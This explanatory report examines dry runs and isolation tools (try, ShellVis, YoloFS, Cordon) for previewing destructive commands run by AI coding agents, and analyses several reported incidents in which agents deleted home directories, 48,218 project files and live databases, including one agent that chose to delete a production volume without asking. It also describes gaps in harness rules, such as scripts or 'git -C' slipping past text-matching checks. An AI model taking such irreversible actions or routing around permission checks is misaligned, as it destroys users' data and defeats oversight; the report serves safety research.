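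The list gives `reports` only one line, as `git clean` would, because OverlayFS replaces the whiteouts for the individual files with a single one for the directory. The label "Modified/added" also doesn't show whether `delete.txt` is new or replaces last month's version. But the real files are still in place, so the user can run `find reports` and `cat delete.txt` in another window to see what a commit would destroy.

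`try` can also preview a series of separate commands. The option `-N` stores one command's changes under a name, and `-L` lets the next command run as if those changes had already happened. An agent could preview its second command this way before anyone has approved the first.

Lamprou and colleagues show how this can catch a mistake that is hard to see in the code. They asked a language model for a script that cleans up its own directory, and it wrote this:

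```
rm -fr "$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/*
```

The part in the middle is supposed to produce the script's directory. If the user starts the script with `sh delete.sh`, the name has no slash for `${0%/*}` to cut at, so `cd` tries to enter the script file and fails. The middle part is then empty, and `rm` receives `/*`. Under `try`, the user sees a list that begins with `/home` and `/etc`, each marked as deleted, and can still answer no.

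### Comparison with built-in dry runs

`find` has no dry run, but `try -n find . -name '*tmp*' -delete` can preview the deletion. Because the preview runs the command with `-delete` in place, it would reveal a misplaced `-delete` or a directory that becomes empty along the way. According to the README of binpash's *try*, `-n` prints the name of the directory holding the changes, and `try summary` lists those changes.

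Lamprou and colleagues also ran `try -n` on five programs that do have a dry run, including `git clean`, rsync and `patch`. Its list of effects matched the program's own dry run for all but two. For `rename`, `try` listed a deletion and a creation, while `rename`'s own dry run showed one name changing to another. For rsync with `--log-file`, `try` captured the full log, while rsync's own dry run left out the transfers.

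| | Built-in dry run | Same command under `try` |
|---|---|---|
| Available for | Programs whose authors wrote one | Most Linux commands |
| Average time in the tests | 0.03 seconds | 0.26 seconds |
| Extra disk space | Almost none | A copy of every file written |
| Steps that depend on earlier ones | Often missing | Included |
| Remote changes | Some programs can preview them | Happen immediately |
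| After approval | The command runs again | `try` applies the stored changes |

A quarter of a second is barely noticeable, but `try` also does all of the command's work, which can take much longer. rsync's dry run of a 40-gigabyte backup sends no file contents, while `try` would write all 40 gigabytes to the upper directory. Moving a large video to another folder is normally instant, but under `try` it means copying the whole file, as Zhong and colleagues point out about OverlayFS. Deletions are quick because a whiteout takes up almost no space.

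Five scripts written by ChatGPT took between 1.1 and 1.9 times as long to run under `try` as they did normally. Most of the fixed overhead comes from setting up the file system and the namespace. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) avoids both by intercepting the program's system calls. The tool has a general `--dry-run` option and adds about 5 milliseconds to a command's start, so a harness could use it for every command an agent runs.

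A command may also behave differently in isolation. For example, `pkill server && rm -r cache` stops a program and, if that succeeds, deletes its files. Under `try`, the script has access only to processes started inside the namespace, so `pkill` finds no server and fails, `rm` never runs, and the list of changes is empty. If the user concludes that the script is harmless and runs it normally, the script will stop the server and delete `cache`.

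A process under `try` appears to be the administrator, so it ignores write permissions and may delete a file that the real run couldn't. But it can't work on files that belong to other users, so a script that needs to will fail.

### Committing after the files have changed

Most of these differences stop mattering if the user commits the changes, because `try` applies the changes it has already shown instead of running the command again, much as Terraform does with a saved plan. If a colleague saves `results.csv` while the user is reading the preview of a `git clean -f`, the commit deletes only the files that Git found earlier.

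However, the commit can destroy newer work in places the command did touch. Suppose a colleague saves `reports/2024/mar.csv` while Anna is reading the list above. The stored change is a whiteout for the whole of `reports`, so committing it deletes the new file too. Running the script again would have been safer, because `find` would have detected that the directory was no longer empty. An edit to an existing file can also be lost, because `try` replaces the whole file with its own version.

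*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a file system that prevents such conflicts by making the original read-only while isolated copies of it exist. Several agents can try different solutions at once, each in its own copy. When the first agent commits, BranchFS invalidates the other copies because the files they started from have changed. Keeping the original read-only is reasonable if the agents finish in a minute, but awkward if a person takes an hour to review the result and colleagues need to edit the files meanwhile. A simpler precaution with `try` is to check, just before committing, whether any of the listed files and directories have changed since the command started.

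The user can also commit only part of the list. Lamprou and colleagues mention someone who ran a machine-learning job under `try` and kept only the best of the models it saved. A partial commit works for files that don't depend on each other, but if the user keeps a new file without the new directory it belongs in, `try` can only print a warning.

### ShellVis and the effects of each line

`try` reports what a script has changed by the end, but not which line changed it. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) presents an editor companion that runs the script in isolation each time the user saves it. Beside each command, the tool shows the text the command printed, the shell variables it changed and the files it added, altered or removed. For a loop, the user chooses which repetition to view with a slider.

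ShellVis stacks two layers on top of the real files to separate each command's changes from the next command's. Each command writes to the top layer. ShellVis then records the changes and moves them to the lower layer, leaving the top one empty for the next command.

In the main ShellVis example, a script is meant to sort photos into folders by year with `mv $f $year`. The folders don't exist yet, so `mv` renames the first photo from 2022 to a file called `2022`, and the next photo from that year overwrites it. ShellVis shows this beside the `mv` line without changing the real photos. The user then adds a `mkdir` command above that line and saves again.

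Seven people with between 1 and 20 years of shell experience tried ShellVis on four tasks. One task was to check a script that deletes users' folders by running `rm -rf "users/$LINE"` for each name in a file. The participants discovered that a blank line in the file would have made the script delete all users' folders. All seven rated both the line-by-line feedback and the isolation 5 out of 5. Three had previously put `echo` in front of dangerous commands as a home-made dry run.

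This is good evidence that people like the tool, but not that it prevents mistakes. The study had no comparison group, and Horowitz and Heer designed the tasks to suit ShellVis's features. Some participants also noticed that they could miss a problem in one repetition of a loop while the slider was set to another.

The prototype isn't safe for everyday use. It runs on macOS, where it isolates only relative paths. A command such as `rm -r /Users/anna/old` would delete the real directory, and because ShellVis runs the script at every save, this could happen before the user had finished writing it. Horowitz and Heer say a Linux version could fix this. ShellVis is also slow, taking 3.5 seconds to run the photo script instead of 0.5.

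### Agents that see their own changes

An agent can use the list of changes to catch its own mistakes. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that stores an agent's changes until the user commits them. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed and lets it go back to an earlier state.

YoloFS was tested with Claude Code on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of them. With it, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8, although nobody had told it to look for any. In the other 3, it saw the changes but treated them as normal. One of these was a deployment script that copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The changes were still uncommitted, so a user could have rejected them, but only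 by recognising a problem that the agent had missed.

### Cordon and a whole task as one transaction

Some damage is visible only across several steps. An agent investigating an outage might read a log that contains a password, summarise it, save a note and post the summary to the team's chat. Each step is reasonable, but together they could leak the password.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, treat everything an agent does for one task as a single transaction, meaning a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Cordon sits in the harness and intercepts each tool call, which is a request from the model to run a command, edit a file or send a message. It handles the calls in three ways:

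- Changes to local files go to a separate copy, and the agent's later commands read from that copy.
- Messages and other outgoing actions wait in a queue called the effect outbox.
- Cordon keeps a record of which results each later change or message was based on.

At the end, Cordon checks all of this against its rules. It then applies the file changes and sends the messages, discards everything, or asks a person about a specific action. In the outage example, the record connects the chat message to the log that contains the password, even if the summary no longer does.

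Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks in which an agent would do something harmful, such as deleting many files in a directory where it had permission to work. Without protection, the harm happened in all 45. Versions of nine existing kinds of defence stopped the harmful action in 14 tasks, detected it too late in 5 and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it in all 45 before it took effect.

Cordon's perfect score probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere, because the same researchers chose both the rules and the harmful tasks. The comparison is also weaker evidence against the other defences than it appears, because each of the nine faced only five tasks. The result therefore doesn't show how many tasks a combination of them would have stopped.

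Cordon's effect on how long a task took depended on what happened when it found a problem. An average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon, 31.4 seconds if a person approved every risky action (including the wait for approval), and 23.6 seconds if Cordon rejected those actions, because the agent then stopped early. These were all harmful tasks, so the times don't show how much Cordon would slow down ordinary work. On two sets of harmless tasks, the agent succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it, but the paper doesn't report how long those tasks took.

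Cordon undid a failed step in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue properly in all 15 trials. With `git reset` followed by `git clean`, the agent could do so in 12, and the method failed where the step had changed a file's permissions. But Cordon's snapshots leave out directories such as `.git` and `node_modules` to save time. A preview of `git clean` could therefore be wrong, since Git needs `.git` to know which files are untracked.

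### Effects that isolation can't hold back

OverlayFS captures only changes to files. If a script deletes old orders from a database on another machine, the database deletes them as soon as the request arrives. `try` then shows a list of changes that leaves out the deleted orders and prompts the user to commit those changes. Answering no won't bring the orders back. The same thing happens with a database on the same machine if the script reaches it over a network connection, because the server runs outside the isolated view and writes to the real disk.

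Discarding the files can make things worse. Suppose somebody runs `try terraform apply` with the state file on the local disk. Terraform creates real servers, but the updated state file goes to the upper directory. If the user then discards the changes, the servers keep running but Terraform has no record of them. For Terraform and `kubectl`, the built-in preview is much better.

With `-x`, `try` runs a command without network access. This prevents remote changes, but a script that needs a reply will fail at its first request, and the list will cover only what it did up to then. Sandlock can instead limit a program to approved addresses, though a request to an approved address still takes effect immediately. Horowitz and Heer suggest pausing at each request so that the user can approve it, cancel it or type in the reply they expect. They haven't tested this, and it would be tedious for a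 script that makes hundreds of requests.

Cordon can hold back an email because the agent sends it through a tool that Cordon controls, and the rest of the task rarely depends on a reply. Many other actions can't be delayed. *Atomix* (2026), a paper on another transaction system for agents, gives the example of booking a trip. The agent can cancel a flight reservation for a full refund and a hotel booking for a fee, but it can't recall the confirmation email. It would have to make both reservations immediately to find out whether they succeed, and hold the email until both are settled. If the user then rejects the trip, the preview will have cost the hotel's cancellation fee.

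Isolation also can't undo a leak of private data. A program under `try` can normally read the user's private files and send them anywhere, so running an unfamiliar makefile this way would protect the files from changes but wouldn't keep the passwords in them secret. The project's README warns against using `try` for commands the user doesn't already trust. Its `-i` option hides chosen files from the command, which helps if the user knows in advance where the secrets are. YoloFS can ask the user for permission when a command tries to open a protected file, before the command can read it.

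## Would a preview have stopped recorded deletions by AI agents?

After an agent deletes the wrong files, people often wish it had previewed the deletion. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about the loss of roughly 370 GB, one user asks for "dry-run previews before large deletion operations". Whether a preview would have helped depends on what ran, whether a preview was available, what it would have shown, and whether a reader would have noticed the mistake.

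The answer differs a lot across the six cases below, which date from December 2025 to September 2026. Most of the details come from the people who lost the data. The preview outputs described here are inferences from how each command works.

### A home directory at the end of the line

On 8 December 2025, according to Docker's *coding agent horror stories the rm rf incident*, a Reddit user called LovesWorkin reported that Claude Code had wiped a whole Mac. The user had asked it to clean up packages in an old repository. *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a copy of the post, includes the command:

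```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three arguments look like directories in the project, but the fourth is the user's home directory. Claude later identified the mistake from the user's log, in a reply that Willison (2025) quotes. The post and that reply are the only evidence for the case.

Running `printf '<%s>\n' tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` first would have printed something like `</Users/anna/>` on the fourth line. Anyone who read that would have seen the mistake. They would probably have seen it in the original command too, so the preview would mainly have given them a second chance to notice it.

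Some other previews would have been worse. `find tests patches plan ~/` lists the project's files first and then everything in the home directory, perhaps a million lines. A harness that shortens long output might show only the project's files. GNU's `rm -rfI` would have prompted for confirmation to remove four arguments, the number the agent intended.

### When $HOME means two different directories

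In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted files while working in Codex, the company's coding agent. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, investigated "a handful of reports" and described the most common case (quoted in Willison, 2026). The user had given Codex full access, with no sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files a command can touch) and no automatic review. The model tried to point the variable `$HOME` to a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Techzine connects this with a developer who lost nearly everything on a Mac.

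Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the commands. This is one way it could happen:

```
export HOME=$(mktemp -d)
npm test
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line creates a temporary directory and stores its path in `HOME`, the second runs the project's tests, and the third deletes the temporary directory. This is safe if the lines run as a single script. But if the harness starts a new shell for each line, `HOME` is back to its usual value by the third line, and `rm` deletes the user's files.

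A preview would work here only if it ran under the same conditions as the deletion. Running `printf '<%s>\n' "$HOME"` in a new shell would print the real home directory and make the mistake obvious, but adding it to the end of the first line would print a harmless temporary path.

A Cursor user's report, *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, describes a related problem in which the agent passed a badly quoted `rmdir` command from PowerShell to the older Windows shell, `cmd`, and the path was split in the process. Printing the path in PowerShell would probably have shown it intact. The user had approved the work beforehand, but the agent had described only a fix and hadn't listed what it would delete.

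The `$HOME` mistake doesn't explain every loss from that month. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) mentions the developer Bruno Lemos, whose production database disappeared after the model ran "destructive integration tests". A preview of the home directory's path would not have helped him. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) also records lost databases.

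### 614 links into the live project

The wrong path was easy to recognise in the first two cases, but in a loss that a developer reported in September 2026, every path on the list could have looked right.

The developer was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data, and had told Claude Code to work on copies without changing the originals. Ten of the eleven jobs went well, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The last job was to rebuild a test copy of the project, called the mirror. The agent found that the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote another to clear out the old copy, according to Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026).

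The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. The script didn't delete the junctions, but it followed them and deleted the files they led to. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 7,332 from the old mirror and 48,218 from the live project.

The agent then wrote to the developer, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something." By then the script had finished, and it had also deleted much of the project's Git data. Git could still list thousands of file names but had lost their contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

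The agent wrote the script itself, so a dry run would have existed only if the agent had added one. Suppose it had, and the dry run searched the folders in the same way as the real run. A live file reached through a junction would have appeared under the first of these paths (the names are invented), although it was really stored at the second:

```
D:\mirror\prices\2019.csv
D:\live\prices\2019.csv
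```

A preview would therefore have looked right and misled its reader, even if it had listed every file rather than just the folders, because every path would have started with `D:\mirror`.

The number of files is more revealing, but only with something to compare it to. The mirror was a copy of a large project, so 55,550 files might have seemed reasonable. If the agent had also counted the mirror's own files without entering the junctions, it would have found about 7,300. A plan to delete more than seven times that many should have worried anyone. The script counted its deletions, but the total was available only after they were done.

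The clearest preview would have printed each file's real location. The most dangerous would have come from a listing program that skips junctions, because the deletion script follows them. It would have correctly listed about 7,300 files but left out any the script would reach through junctions.

All of this depends on one developer's account, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* links the story to a Reddit post that is no longer available. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* repeats TechRadar's reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation.

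### A test of a deletion guard

Sebastien Guillemot lost a 700 GB home directory in August 2026 while Claude was testing a safeguard against this kind of loss. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, he was tired of agents leaving junk in `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files, and asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own folder there and clear it afterwards.

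Fable suggested checking for running agents before deleting anything, but Guillemot found the resulting code too complicated. Fable then started a second copy of itself to look for faults. Anthropic's harness flagged the script as risky and switched to a less capable model, Opus 5, and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 ran a test that compared the deletion targets with `/tmp` and the home directory.

The guard seems to have passed, and the clean-up after the test then deleted the home directory. Tom's Hardware attributes this to a "variable collision", meaning that two parts of a script used the same variable for different things. An invented script shows how a test can pass and still do this:

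```
target=$(mktemp -d)
# ... other tests use this temporary folder ...
target="$HOME"
if allowed "$target"; then echo FAIL; else echo PASS; fi
rm -rf "$target"
```

The fourth line checks that the guard blocks deletion of the home directory. It does, so the script prints `PASS`. The last line is supposed to remove the temporary folder, but `target` now holds the path to the home directory, and this `rm` doesn't go through the guard.

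A preview of the clean-up tool would have listed folders in `/tmp` and looked fine. A preview of the test, made for example by running it under `try` or by replacing `rm` with a command that prints its arguments, would have listed the home directory, which Guillemot would surely have recognised. But people rarely think to preview a safety test. A harness that requires a preview whenever an agent types `rm` might also miss the deletion, because the command it receives could be `bash test.sh`.

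Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model may have contributed. That is possible, but nobody has shown that Fable would have written a safer test.

### A preview that emptied a database

In another case from July 2026, the command that did the damage was a kind of preview. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells a Reddit post by a developer who had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands on its own.

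The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database toolkit Prisma that prints the differences between two versions of a database's structure. The command may need a "shadow" database, a disposable one that Prisma empties and rebuilds from the project's saved history of changes. The agent gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated history. This affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the old history didn't include them. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild part of the site.

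Antipov recommends dry runs and reviewing changes before running a command. This is good advice for most commands, but it would have helped here only if the reviewer had also checked the preview command. An agent following a rule to preview every database change might well have run the same command.

The useful check would have been to print the address passed to `--shadow-database-url` and compare it with the live database's address. Prisma could also refuse to empty a shadow database that already contains data, which would work even if nobody read the printed address.

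### PocketOS and the missing preview

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a Cursor agent using Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's database in nine seconds. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that rental companies lost access to bookings and customer records during a 30-hour outage. PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

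Mallett doesn't mention a preview. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an online discussion, probably about the same incident, that mentions the hosting company Railway and covers how to separate destructive `curl` calls from legitimate ones. `curl` sends requests to web services, and it can preview a deletion only if the service offers a way to do so. It's unclear from these accounts whether Railway's interface did. A permission check like Amazon EC2's `DryRun` wouldn't have helped, since the agent evidently had permission.

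The agent could perhaps have requested the details of the storage volume before deleting it. If it had mistaken the live database for a test copy, the name or the date of the latest booking might have revealed the error. But if it had correctly identified the database and chosen deletion as a fix, the preview would only have confirmed that this was the volume it meant to delete.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the agent's explanation, in which it said it had decided to delete the volume to "fix" a credential mismatch and should have asked first. This is weak evidence of its reasoning at the time, because models can give plausible but inaccurate accounts of their mistakes. But a person asked to approve deleting the company's database would almost certainly have refused, even without a preview.

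### What the previews would have shown

| Case | Preview available? | Likely output | Would a reader have seen the error? | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `~/` deletion | Not in `rm`, but `printf` works | Full path of the home directory | Yes, and in the command as well | User's post |
| Codex and `$HOME` | The same | Home directory, if printed in the right shell | Yes | OpenAI |
| 48,218 files | Only if the agent had written one | 55,550 paths that seem to be in the mirror | Only from two counts or the files' real locations | User's post |
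| Guillemot | Yes, under `try` or by printing the targets | Home directory | Yes, if someone had previewed the test | Press report |
| Prisma | The command was a preview | Differences in structure | No, the damage came first | User's post |
| PocketOS | Unclear | Perhaps the volume's name | A person, probably; the agent, perhaps not | Founder's account |

The DataTalks.Club deletion belongs with the more hopeful rows, because a destroy plan would have listed the production resources.

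A "yes" in the table means that the information would have been there for a reader who was paying attention. Someone approving the command could still have missed it. `~/` is easy to spot when one already knows that the command destroyed a Mac, but most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts let a clearly dangerous command through.

In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had let the agent act without approval, so only the agent would have read any preview.

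They also sorted the models' mistakes by type, and a report could count under more than one. In 76 reports, the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files the user had asked it to archive. In 50, it understood the task but went too far, and in 27 it used a tool incorrectly. A list of targets seems most useful for the last two types, because the agent can compare it with what it meant to do. An agent with the wrong goal may find what it expects on the list. These counts include overwritten files and leaked passwords as well as deletions, so they don't show what share of deletions a preview could stop.

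### What public incidents leave out

If an agent previews a deletion, notices the wrong directory and corrects the command, nothing is lost and there's little reason to report it. If previews stopped 95 of every 100 mistaken deletions, the public would mostly hear about the other five, and previews would look useless. Collecting only cases without a preview would make previews look effective, because it's always possible to imagine one that would have prevented the deletion.

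Vaughan points out that all the reported GPT-5.6 deletions happened with full access and no sandbox. The sandbox probably prevented some losses, but to compare the two modes we would also need to know how many people worked in each and how often the model tried to delete something it shouldn't.

The largest collection to address this problem directly is *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), built from 487 public disclosures. It includes 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain nothing about whether a safeguard worked. Kumar and colleagues note that "controls that hold are seldom reported" and conclude that the registry can't measure how often agents fail or how well any safeguard works.

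Among the cases where a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those involving agents that needed approval and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. The difference may come from how the cases reached the public rather than from approval, because 23 of the 25 cases in the approval group were security researchers' disclosures or demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collects failures from 185 papers and from issues that users reported on GitHub, so it similarly leaves out runs that succeeded without incident.

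### Experiments with warnings before an action

Experiments can count the mistakes that a check prevents, but the available ones test something slightly different from a dry run.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that checks shell commands for bad syntax, missing programs and nonexistent options before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of valid ones. A check like this prevents many failed commands, but it isn't designed to stop `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which is a valid command that deletes the user's home directory.

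Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested forecasts of what an action would lead to. The forecasts came from a language model, whereas a dry run's output comes from the program that will do the work. In one setting the agent could consult the forecast and decide for itself. In the other, the system checked each eligible action and sent it back for revision if the forecast was bad. These are the scores out of 100 for following safety rules in office-style computer tasks:

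| Model | No forecast | Agent may consult it | Forecast can block the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

Optional forecasts made two models slightly safer and two slightly less safe. Blocking made all four safer, but it used about six times as much text processing, and GLM's task completion score fell from 85.7 to 77.3. In simulated household tasks, only one of the four models had a larger share of jobs confirmed as both successful and safe with blocking.

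The agents often responded to a forecast without becoming safer. In the computer tasks, they changed their action about nine times out of ten after consulting one, but the change improved safety in at most 20% of the cases assessed. Some of the safety gains remained when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the forecasts, so perhaps being made to reconsider helps a little, whatever the forecast contains.

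A dry run should be more accurate than a model's guess, but that may not be enough. Zhao and colleagues also tried predictions they had verified in a sandbox, and the agents still broke safety rules later in the task. The YoloFS test was more encouraging, but its projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changed files were short. Finding the problem among 55,550 paths would be much harder.

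A better experiment would rebuild real incidents and run each one many times, with and without a preview. It would also include ordinary deletions, to measure how often a preview makes an agent abandon safe work. Researchers have started rebuilding incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) is a project to do this, and it cites a benchmark that replays twelve real incidents.

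## Should AI agents be required to preview destructive commands?

Public incidents don't reveal how many losses previews prevent, so the case for requiring them depends on an argument with five premises:

1. Agents sometimes choose the wrong targets, and the losses can be serious.
2. A preview often reveals the mistake.
3. Someone or something competent compares the preview with the task.
4. The real run affects the targets that the preview listed.
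5. The preview costs less than the losses it prevents.

If all five hold for a command, agents should have to preview it. All five hold for only some commands, so the value of a requirement depends heavily on which commands it covers and who enforces it.

### Objections to the premises

Agents rarely choose the wrong target. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Only 720 needed approval, and an automatic reviewer rejected 7 of those. But an agent that makes 100 deletions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong will make a mistake about every 100 days, and a company may run hundreds of agents. A single mistake can also be very large. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods and queued deletions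 that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

The second premise fails when a preview is missing, incomplete or itself destructive, as `make -n` and the Prisma command can be. Requiring a preview of every command may also encourage useless ones, such as the same command with `echo` in front. A dry-run mode for a whole agent can have gaps too. MetaCPAN's *Claude::Agent::DryRun* documents a third-party add-on that blocks file-writing tools but lets custom tools run by default, because it can't detect whether they change anything. The documentation warns against relying on it for security. A requirement can avoid most of these problems by covering only commands with tested previews, with other safeguards for the rest.

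The third premise is probably the weakest. People approve prompts without reading them, and an agent that is about to delete reports it was asked to archive will see the reports it expects on the list, so the list won't alert it to the mistake.

It is best for something other than the agent to check the list of what a command will affect. A harness can check whether every path is inside the directory the user named, and a second model can compare the list with the user's own words. Both can make mistakes, but either can catch a home directory in a list that should contain only temporary files.

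The fourth premise may not hold if the preview is out of date, but the harness can run the preview again just before the deletion, or use a saved plan if the program offers one.

The usual objection to the fifth premise is delay. `git clean -n` normally takes a fraction of a second, but a person might take an hour to answer a request for approval, and an agent working overnight might have to wait until morning. In OpenAI's sample, manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions. However, agents can be required to preview commands without asking the user about each one, because the harness can run every preview automatically and interrupt the user only when the list contains something unexpected.

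### Three places to put the requirement

The weakest requirement is an instruction to the model, such as "always run `git clean -n` first". Claude Code users can put this in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project instructions that both the agent and its classifier read. The agent can still overlook it or treat a case as an exception. An instruction typed into the conversation can also disappear when Claude Code shortens a long session, so Anthropic's *Permission modes* recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

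A harness rule doesn't depend on the agent's memory. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule forces a prompt, a "deny" rule blocks the command, and a hook runs the user's own program before each tool call. A hook suits a preview best because it can inspect the full command. Text-matching rules are less thorough. Anthropic warns that a rule for `git push` misses `git -C <dir> push`, which pushes from another directory. A rule for `git clean` would likewise miss `git -C <dir> clean`, and neither rule would catch the command inside a script.

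*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research harness that refuses to overwrite a file unless the agent has read it in the current session. The harness also compares a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, to detect changes made since that reading. The check is part of the file-editing tools, so the agent could apparently still overwrite the file with a shell command. The researchers kept the check on throughout, so the study doesn't measure how much damage it prevents.

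He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, go further by enforcing the order of tool calls. One of their rules allows an agent to cancel an airline reservation only if an earlier call checked that same reservation and found that the passenger hadn't flown yet. A preview requirement could take the same form:

> Before every deletion, the agent ran a preview in the same directory with the same arguments, and the preview's list passed the comparison with the task.

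SOTERIA verifies an agent's whole plan against such rules before the agent makes any tool calls, then checks each call again as it happens. Across 207 tasks, no agent using it broke a rule, while the other systems followed the rules in at most 93% of cases. Agents also completed about 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best alternative, partly because the plan gave them another route when the monitor blocked a call. But people had to check the rules by hand, and the tasks used tools with clearly labelled inputs. Establishing that two shell commands have the same targets is much harder.

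The third option is for the tool itself to block the command. Git blocks `git clean` without `-f`, but the user can supply `-f` without running a preview. Agent First CLI's *Signal Danger* proposes a stricter method in which the dry run returns a one-time code, such as `8f3a9b`, and the real run works only with `--confirm=8f3a9b`. The agent has to run the preview, but as the proposal acknowledges, it can copy the code without considering the list. The code would be more useful if the tool computed it from the list of targets, because any change to the list would then invalidate the code.

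| Requirement | Who can bypass it in ordinary use |
|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The agent, by forgetting it or making an exception; the user, by deleting it |
| Harness rule | The user, by choosing a mode without checks; the agent, by using a script or command that the rule doesn't cover |
| Refusal by the tool | Anyone who adds the force option or copies the code; the agent, by using another program such as `rm` |

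Many users turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A company can block the mode through centrally managed settings that individual developers can't override.

### Proposals for command-line tools

Two other design proposals would make dry runs much more common. *Dry-run & Idempotency* would require every command that changes anything to support a `--dry-run` flag that lists each planned action and whether it is reversible. CLI Agent Spec's *Side Effects & Destructive Operations* would have every destructive command support a dry run, and gives its top score only if the preview includes the exact scope and the real run needs `--confirm-destructive`.

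The second proposal also includes a sensible sequence for agents: run the preview, check that the scope is acceptable, then run the command with the confirmation flag. But elsewhere in the proposal, the harness supplies that flag automatically. If the harness does this without first checking the scope, the flag adds no protection.

Familiar tools don't follow these proposals. *Signal Danger* illustrates its design with a `kubectl` preview that counts 47 resources in a namespace, but the real dry run prints only the namespace. The first proposal gives successful dry runs exit code 9, which many existing scripts would treat as a failure.

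The proposals differ on how to handle tools that have no dry run. CLI Agent Spec suggests extra caution with names containing words such as "delete", "clean" or "wipe". Agent First CLI argues that such lists are always incomplete and would require approval for any write operation that has no preview. This is safer, but the harness still needs its own list or classifier to identify which commands write something.

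### What current agents and standards require

Claude Code's rules depend on its permission mode. In auto mode, now the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions, the classifier's standard rules block `git clean -fd`, `terraform destroy` and applying any Terraform plan that would destroy resources. Users can clear many of these blocks by naming the exact action, but a general request isn't enough. Anthropic says "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, for example, and it presumably wouldn't authorise `git clean -fdx` either.

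The `git status` check that the harness runs for the classifier normally leaves out ignored files, so it wouldn't list an ignored `settings.env` that `git clean -fdx` is about to delete.

Claude Code comes closest to requiring a preview when another command produces the targets. In `rm -rf $(./old-releases.sh)`, for example, the script prints the directories to delete. By default, Claude Code treats this command like an attempt to delete the home directory, so an ordinary allow rule can't approve it. Anthropic has the agent run the script first, then write the resulting paths into the `rm` command. In auto mode, the classifier also blocks `rm -rf "$VAR"` if it can't see where the variable got its value.

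This is a good rule because the agent and classifier read the same path that `rm` receives. It would have made the July mistake with `$HOME` much easier to notice. But it doesn't list what is inside each directory, and users can switch off the check on command output.

Other modes are more permissive. In `acceptEdits` mode, Claude Code approves most `rm` commands inside the working directory without asking. It still asks before deleting the home directory or the whole working directory. Some of these protections remain even in the mode that skips permission prompts, unless the user also turns on `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

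Codex relies mainly on a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual preset lets Codex edit files and run commands inside the project automatically, but requires approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. The project's `.git` directory is read-only, but untracked files are writable, so `git clean -fdx` could delete them without approval. OpenAI recommends starting with a clean `git status` and committing often, which protects most work but not ignored files. A stricter setting requires approval for destructive Git operations.

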